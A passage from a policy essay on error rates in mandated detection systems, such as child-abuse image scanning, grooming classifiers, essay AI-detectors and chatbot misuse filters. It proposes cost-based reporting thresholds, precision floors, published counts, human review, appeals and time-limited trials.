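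Ofcom avoided a numerical limit because it wanted one set of standards for terrorism and child abuse content, and detecting terrorist content takes far more judgment about context than matching known abuse images. But the minister could have approved a separate limit for each kind of tool. The audit also applies only to technology notices, so British platforms won't need an accredited classifier when they start searching public posts for unknown abuse images next year.

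## What the cases share and how a threshold should be set

None of the laws that require detection sets a maximum error rate, and no single number would suit them all. The detectors differ in how rare their targets are, how their operators count mistakes, and what happens to people when the software is wrong.

| Case | Base rate | What counts as an error | Measured error figure | Who reviews a flag | What a wrong flag does to a person | What a miss costs |
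|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | At least 1 in 690,000, if it scanned 3 billion files | A reported file that reviewers reject | 99.6% of flags | Amazon staff, after reporting | Nothing known | An abuse image stays online |
| Known images in EU messages | About 1 in 370,000 at Microsoft | Differs by company | 0.54% of flags at Google | Company staff, though EU law does not require it for each match | Lost account, police report | An offender keeps sharing |
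| New images and grooming | Unknown | A flag on which moderators take no action | 13% of flags at Yubo | Company staff, then police | Lost account, police search | A child's abuse continues |
| Apple's plan (never used) | Unknown | A harmless photo that matches the list | 3 in 100 million photos | Apple staff, after about 30 matches | Lost account, report to NCMEC | Offenders with fewer matches go unnoticed |
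| AI-text detectors | 12% of British students admit submitting AI text | Human text labeled as AI | Usually under 1% of human texts for Pangram and GPTZero | A teacher | Lower grade, disciplinary record | A cheat keeps the grade |
| Misuse filters | Unknown, presumably tiny | A refused harmless request | 0.05% of ordinary requests at Anthropic | Usually nobody | A refusal or a weaker answer | Possibly mass deaths |
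| Reports of violent users | Unknown | Disputed | None published | Two rounds of company staff at OpenAI | Police visit, sometimes arrest | Possibly deaths |
| Labels on AI content | Unknown, probably high | Real content labeled as AI | None published | Usually nobody | Lost credibility | Viewers believe a fake |

The measured base rates for abuse images are a few in a million or lower. Most of the other base rates are guesses. The error figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of harmless requests that were refused, and Google's 0.54% is the share of flags that were wrong. Although Anthropic's figure is about a tenth of Google's, nearly all of Anthropic's refusals may be wrong, whereas more than 99 in 100 of Google's flags were right. Review often comes late or not at all, and it can repeat the software's mistake, as it did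 with the father who photographed his son for a doctor.

Student essays are the main exception to the low base rates in these cases. AI writing is common enough that most flags from a good detector are right, so the remaining problem is the honest student who is flagged and can't prove their honesty. The consequences of errors vary even more, from a chemist who can try another tool when a chatbot refuses a question to a man whom police hold for 54 days. Misuse filters do mild harm when they flag innocent people, but their misses can be catastrophic, which is a reason to set a low threshold. With essay detectors, a false flag does serious harm and a miss does modest harm, which is a reason to set a high threshold.

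### The cost rule

Suppose a flag has a probability p of being right. Acting on it does a harm C(wrong flag) if the person is innocent. Ignoring it does a harm C(miss) if the case is real. Acting does less harm on average when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(wrong flag)

which rearranges to

p > C(wrong flag) / (C(wrong flag) + C(miss))

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. He points out that refusing a large credit card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

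Each cost has to be the difference between acting and not acting, so C(miss) is only the harm that acting would have prevented. Reports with too little information to use, like Amazon's, prevent almost no harm, so even a correct flag is barely worth sending. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In debates about scanning, it is easy to count the same child twice, once as a benefit of reporting and once as a cost of not reporting.

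The rule also requires a true probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. The correction converts the probability to odds, multiplies them by the odds of a real case at the new base rate, and divides by the odds at the old one. If a developer trained a classifier on files of which half were abuse images, a score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. On a service where 1 picture in 370,000 is an abuse image, the same score means a probability of about 1 in 3,700. This assumes that the pictures on the service otherwise resemble the training files, which they may not.

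### The weakest flag, not the average one

Amazon's precision of 0.4% meant about 250 wrong reports for each correct one. By the cost rule, reporting every flag was better than reporting none only if a miss was more than about 250 times as bad as a wrong report. Someone might well accept that ratio when the miss is a real abuse image, especially since the false reports identified no one.

But Amazon could have reported only some of its matches. Perceptual hashing measures how closely two files match, so a company can report only the close matches. Amazon has not published a breakdown, so the one below is invented, except for the totals.

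| Closeness of match | Flags | Real | Wrong flags for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 4,400 | 4,200 | 0.05 |
| Middling | 93,647 | 150 | 623 |
| Loose | 1,000,000 | 26 | 38,461 |
| All flags | 1,098,047 | 4,376 | 250 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong report, the company should report the close and middling matches but not the loose ones. Reporting the loose matches would prevent 26 misses, which are as bad as 26,000 wrong reports, but it would add almost a million wrong reports. The average for all matches is 250 wrong reports per miss prevented, which is well below 1,000, so using it alone would lead the company to report everything. If a miss is only 300 times as bad, the company should report only the close matches.

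A threshold is in the right place when the weakest flag it lets through only just passes the test. Overall precision can be high even when the weakest flags fail, because strong flags raise the average. A company therefore cannot show that its threshold is right by quoting its overall precision.

### When reviewers run out of time

So far, the burden of each flag has been treated as fixed. In practice, the people who check flags have limited time, so checking a false flag leaves less time for real ones. Suppose a police unit can investigate 1,000 tips a month, and a company considers lowering its threshold.

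| Threshold | Tips a month | Real tips | Real cases found if officers pick tips at random | Real cases found if officers start with the highest-scoring tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Low | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 300 |

The lower threshold flags 200 more real cases, but officers who pick tips at random find 250 fewer than before. If they start with the highest-scoring tips, they investigate the same 1,000 as before and find no more real cases. To find the other 200, they would need information that the detector lacked.

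Extra tips also delay the rest. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying handling times, the average time from a tip's arrival to its completion is 1 divided by the spare capacity. A team that can handle 100 tips a day and receives 90 completes each one about 2.4 hours after it arrives, on average. At 99 a day the average is a full day, and above 100 the backlog grows without limit.

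The cost rule changes once reviewers are fully occupied. A new flag should then reach them only if it is more likely to be real than the flag it displaces, assuming the two cases are equally serious. The size of C(miss) no longer matters, because leaving either flag unreviewed risks a miss. Even someone who believes that no number of false alarms could outweigh one abused child should want fewer false alarms when those alarms keep officers from finding abused children.

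*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups. Officers said they had spent time on reports they should have set aside, and had overlooked reports that seemed minor but could have revealed ongoing abuse. Two reports might look the same, each concerning one decades-old image from an account with a fake name. Most such reports lead nowhere, but occasionally the uploader is abusing a child. Interviews can't show how many cases police miss this way.

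A lawsuit against Meta has produced more evidence. In August, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court held in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Facebook and Instagram had contributed to a public nuisance by harming young people. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit on internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". He was a witness for the state, and "junk" can include correct matches that police can't use. But NCMEC also told the Senate Judiciary Committee of quality problems with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's 2025 reports on online enticement and child sex trafficking, many of which police could not pursue.

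Meta argued in effect that the shortage of police was a separate cause of the harm. The judge answered that a company cannot leave the state to deal with the consequences of its platforms and then blame the state for failing to cope. Whichever side is right, a company that ignores police capacity when setting a threshold will set it too low.

### Objections to weighing costs

Any threshold for reporting users implies a number for how much worse a miss is than a wrong report. A company that reports users at a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous is treating a miss as at least 999 times as bad as a wrong report, even if no one there has thought about it. Some people refuse to put a number on a child's safety, as the European Commission did when it declined to set a minimum number of rescued children for scanning to count as proportionate. But stating the ratio lets other people dispute it.

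A harder objection is that adding up harms ignores who suffers them. A detector that wrongly flags 1,000 people once each makes as many mistakes as one that wrongly flags 10 people 100 times each. But the second can ruin those ten people's lives, because teachers, moderators and police treat repeated flags as confirmation. A regulator could partly address this by counting a person's fifth wrong flag as worse than the first. It could also cap the error rate for the worst-affected group as well as the overall rate, although detecting a difference between the two may take a large sample.

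Defenders of scanning can reply that the harm from misses is concentrated too, since the children a detector fails to find are also few and suffer far more than anyone it wrongly flags. That is true, so the objection doesn't settle the matter. People still disagree about whether a state or company that harms an innocent person does something worse than one that fails to prevent an equal harm by somebody else. Those who think it does will want a higher threshold than adding up the harms alone would give.

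#### Is a high probability enough to punish someone?

Legal philosophers puzzle over purely statistical evidence. The usual example is the gatecrashers case, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made famous in the 1970s. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version in which a thousand people attend a stadium event and only ten have bought tickets. John was there, so the chance that he didn't pay is 99%. Almost nobody thinks a court should convict him on that basis, yet most people would accept video evidence against him that was no more reliable.

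Judith Jarvis Thomson answered that evidence needs a causal connection to the particular act. John's climbing the fence would cause the video, but it would have almost no effect on the crowd figures. Enoch and colleagues ask what would have happened if John had bought a ticket. A court relying on the crowd figures would still have convicted him, because the figures would have been the same. A court relying on a video probably would not have. They call this dependence on the truth "Sensitivity", which is confusing here because it has little to do with a detector's sensitivity. "Truth-tracking" is a clearer name, since the property is closer to a low false positive rate.

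A flag usually tracks the truth in this sense. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would almost certainly not have flagged a picture if the picture had been innocent. That holds even when 99% of its flags are wrong, so truth-tracking can't be enough to justify punishment. Precision isn't enough either, because about 94% of British undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work. A panel that found every student guilty of using it would usually be right, but it would be convicting them as the court convicted John.

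Essay detectors mix the two kinds of evidence. At Turnitin's claimed error rates, a flag is 99% likely to be right if half the essays are AI-written and 55% likely if 1 in 100 are. The essay and the flag are the same in both cases, so the 44-point difference comes from how many classmates used AI. If a student's natural style resembles AI writing, the flag doesn't depend on whether the student used AI, because the software would have flagged an honest essay too.

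It is debatable whether the law should care about truth-tracking. Enoch and colleagues think that it explains people's discomfort but that courts should not give up accuracy for it. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their own children, either one that convicts only on evidence that amounts to knowledge or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They write that choosing the first would be "an objectionable kind of epistemological fetishism".

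They give a practical reason for caution, based on incentives and adapted from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of bad character. If John knows that the court will convict him whether or not he buys a ticket, he has no reason to buy one. Flags can weaken a student's reason to be honest in the same way. At Turnitin's rates, a student who submits AI writing is about 120 times as likely to be flagged as one who doesn't, so students have a good reason to be honest. For a student whose honest essays are flagged 20% of the time, the ratio is only about 4, and honesty gives much less protection from a flag. Sanchirico's point also counts against treating a chatbot user's psychiatric or police history as proof of a threat, since nobody can change their record by behaving well now.

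Other legal philosophers reject this test. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against Michael Pardo, who thinks the law should look for "safety", roughly whether a finding could easily have been wrong. A flag from a scan with 1% precision clearly fails the safety test, so that test may suit mass scanning better.

These arguments concern verdicts. Enoch and colleagues accept that some uses of statistics, perhaps including precautions and decisions about resources, don't raise the worry. A flag that is likely enough to be correct can justify a closer look, a refused answer or a question to a student. Punishment also needs evidence that would probably have been different if the person were innocent, such as a document's history or the results of a device search.

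### A floor on precision

A regulator could forbid a company to report users unless, for example, at least 80% of each tool's flags are correct. The company would have experts check a random sample of flags from the live service, not from a prepared test collection.

The precision floor has to apply to each tool separately, and preferably to each range of scores. Otherwise a company can hide a poor classifier behind good hash matching. If 9,000 hash matches are 99.5% right and 1,000 classifier flags are 10% right, the combined precision is still about 91%.

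Where abuse is very rare, the floor would miss real cases by blocking a detector that does find some. The same software could pass on one service and fail on another just because the second has fewer offenders. That difference is defensible for reports to the police, because users of the second service would face about as many false flags for much less benefit. The floor would be a mistake for misuse filters, where low precision can be sensible. Child protection groups that want wide searches for new images would oppose it, though it would address the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's complaint that critics never say how many errors are acceptable. Some privacy groups would dislike it too, because it implies that scanning everyone can be legitimate if the detector is good enough.

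A floor on sensitivity, the share of real cases that a detector catches, is much harder to enforce. In the Meta case, the state asked for 99% accuracy in detecting new abuse images. According to The Verge Today's *Meta threatens leaving new mexico* (2026), Meta replied that it could never prove it had met any such standard, because the calculation would require it to detect all the CSAM there was. *Meta's Child Sex Abuse Shield Is Top Tier, Safety Expert Says* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a specialist who testified for Meta also conceded that nobody can know how much goes undetected. A company could estimate the amount by sampling, but it would have to look at a huge number of innocent people's pictures. Meta's objection doesn't apply to precision, which a company can estimate from a sample of the flags alone.

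The judge did not adopt the 99%. He ordered Meta to report its rate of detecting new abuse images within 30 days and to improve it by at least 5% over five years, but he set no limit on wrong flags. Meta could comply by lowering its threshold. Suppose it now finds 800 new images in 1,000 flags, and a lower threshold finds 40 more in another 4,000. Meta would meet the target, but precision would fall from 80% to 17%. The order also requires a person to check reports of new abuse images before they leave Meta, so reviewers would probably catch most of the 3,960 extra mistakes, but they would have to look at that many innocent files to do so. An order to detect more images should therefore also limit wrong flags.

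The order binds Meta only for users in New Mexico. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the company will appeal.

### Counts that everyone defines the same way

A precision floor is useless if companies can choose their own definition of an error. For each tool, a regulator could require them to publish

- how many items the tool scanned,
- how many it flagged,
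- how many flags a person reviewed, and how many of those the reviewer confirmed,
- how many users the company banned or reported, and
- how many of those decisions it later reversed.

Anyone could then calculate precision and a close estimate of the false positive rate. Companies can already publish at least some of the figures needed. Amazon's transparency report for 2025 lists 1,120,171 reports filed and 26,500 confirmed, which is 2.4%. Because it lists the web data separately, readers can work out that Amazon counted all of the other 22,124 reports as confirmed, so 2.4% is not the confirmation rate for either the web data or the other reports.

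Without a shared definition of error rate, each side picks its own number. Breyer contrasts the 13% to 20% error rates in the Commission's report with "actual" rates of 50% to 75% that he attributes to German police and a former EU commissioner. The lower figures are Yubo's, for grooming and new images, while the German police figure is the share of tips that describe no crime, so neither is a corrected version of the other.

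A common form won't be enough by itself. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports that eight large platforms filed on new standard templates under the EU's Digital Services Act. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave contradictory information in the two places where they must report. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Regulators would also have to check the counts and penalize platforms for bad ones.

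They would also have to say what counts as good enough. The New Mexico judge refused to appoint a monitor for Meta partly because the state's request was vague. He compared Meta to a factory and said a monitor would normally measure pollution against a set level, but this one would have chosen both the pollutants and the levels.

Publishing counts burdens companies with little more than staff time and embarrassment, but the five companies that report on message scanning in the EU did not use the Commission's standard form for 2024. A fairer objection is that detailed figures could help offenders find the services that detect the least. Publishing only annual totals, without scores or thresholds, would limit that risk.

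### A threshold for each consequence

A flag can lead to a helpline number, a closer look, a ban or a police report. Mistakes do different harm with each response, so each needs its own threshold. The ratios here are illustrative, and the cost rule turns them into probabilities.

| Action | Assumed ratio of costs | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis helpline number | A miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong flag | 0.1% |
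| Send the flag to a trained reviewer | A miss is 100 times as bad | 1% |
| Suspend an account until someone reviews it | A miss is 10 times as bad | 9% |
| Report a user to the police | A miss is 3 times as bad | 25% |
| Ban permanently or impose a penalty | A wrong flag is 10 times as bad | 91% |

The last row matches the jurist William Blackstone's saying, read literally, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The required probability rises down the table partly because a wrong flag does more harm, and partly because milder steps have already prevented some of the harm from a miss. Once a company has suspended an account, for example, making the suspension permanent a week later adds little protection.

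Some regulators are moving the other way. Ofcom's new Codes will call for permanent bans on adults who share abuse images. The New Mexico order requires Meta to disable every account of an adult when it finds evidence of child sexual exploitation, and to block new ones using its most advanced matching tools. A single-strike rule is easy to enforce and makes it harder for offenders to come back. But one mistake removes all of a user's access at once, so the rule is safe only if the evidence for the strike meets the highest standard in the table.

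Companies may object that several thresholds are harder to run and explain than one, but many already handle flags in different ways. OpenAI, for example, shows helpline numbers automatically but has people review a case before it alerts a parent.

### Review before any report

The New Mexico order requires a person to check every report of new CSAM involving users in the state before Meta sends it to NCMEC. EU law has a similar rule for new images and suspected grooming. Neither rule covers matches with known images.

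In the United States, review also matters legally. Grossman and colleagues explain that some courts require police to get a warrant before they open a reported file that nobody at the platform has viewed, while others accept a hash match with a known image instead. Talley testified that about 75% of Meta's reports to New Mexico needed a warrant for this reason, more than from any other platform. The order will not remove the warrants for known images.

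Review takes labor, but often less than companies imply. At ten seconds a file, one person could check Amazon's 1.1 million flags in about 3,050 hours, less than two years of full-time work. Videos would take longer. The stronger objection is that the work can traumatize reviewers, and Grossman and colleagues suggest this is why some platforms skip it for files that match known images. Review also exposes innocent people's private pictures to strangers, so privacy groups may accept it only as a remedy for scanning they would rather prevent.

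Mandates carry another risk in the United States, where courts have so far treated platforms as private parties because their searches are voluntary. Grossman and colleagues warn that a platform may become a government agent if the government tells it what to search for and report. A court could then exclude what the platform finds as the result of an unlawful search. Defense lawyers may try this argument against the New Mexico order, which requires Meta to find more new abuse images. A law that sets accuracy standards for voluntary scanning would probably be safer than one that requires scanning, though it could raise the same question if it specified in detail what to report.

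### Appeal and repair

An appeal helps only if new evidence can change the result. Google kept a father's account closed after the police had cleared him, and the officer who found Orion Newby responsible at Adelphi also rejected his appeal. A useful rule would send appeals to someone who took no part in the first decision, require that person to consider outside evidence, and make the company correct any false report with everyone who received it, including the police. Amazon made such a correction when it retracted its false reports to NCMEC.

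The New Mexico order protects some users better than others. Meta must ask people whom it estimates to be under 13 for proof of age. They have 30 days to provide it before Meta marks the account for deletion, and they can appeal. Warning users before the harm is a good model, but the judge noted that people of about that age often have no identification, so a real 13-year-old may be unable to prove their age. For adults whom Meta bans under the one-strike rule, the order sets out no appeal. Meta must also have a person review any user's report of child exploitation within 48 hours, while age appeals need only be "timely".

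Appeals take staff time, and guilty people will use them too. Police have a good reason to resist immediate notice, because a suspect who learns of a report can destroy evidence. A company could delay the notice for a fixed period unless the police ask for longer. Innocent people would then wait without knowing why they had lost their accounts, which is a serious harm if police are slow.

### Trial periods and plans for measuring errors

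A time limit forces lawmakers to look at a law's results before they renew it. The EU put one on its permission to scan messages. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament proposed ending the permission in August 2027, while the Commission proposed April 2028. Parliament also wanted to limit searches for grooming and new images to targeted cases that followed a concrete report, which would have raised the base rate among the messages scanned.

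The EU's experience shows how a time limit can fail as a test. The Commission found the data too poor to judge whether scanning was proportionate, but supported an extension. When the permission lapsed in April 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports that they condemned the EU's "irresponsible failure" to give them legal certainty. A trial period needs a result that would end it, such as a precision below the floor for two reporting periods in a row, and scanning has to stop when the trial ends. Companies will object to the uncertainty, and child protection groups will object that abuse goes undetected during a gap. Lawmakers can shorten the gap by requiring the results several months before the expiry date.

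Wilde would act earlier, by having authorities register a measurement plan before they order a search for new material. No law requires one. She asks only for a design, because results can't exist yet, and argues that if nobody can write a credible design, "that is the answer". She compares scanning with the polygraph, whose supporters could not show the US National Academies in 2003 that it did no net harm.

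A plan is the easiest of these rules to write and the hardest to get around, because it has to name the people who will judge the flags and the baseline they will use. But an authority could approve a poor plan or ignore bad results, so the plan would need to set a precision floor in advance and specify who must stop the scan if the detector falls below it. The plan should also state what can't be measured, which for new images is mainly how many the detector misses.

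Wilde expects privacy advocates to dislike her concession that detection of known images could work, and child protection groups to dislike her claim that no one can evaluate a search of everyone for new ones. The second objection is partly right, because a company can measure the search's precision, the part of its performance that matters most to the people it flags, from a sample of a few hundred flags. A company or authority that won't include this measurement in a plan has little excuse.
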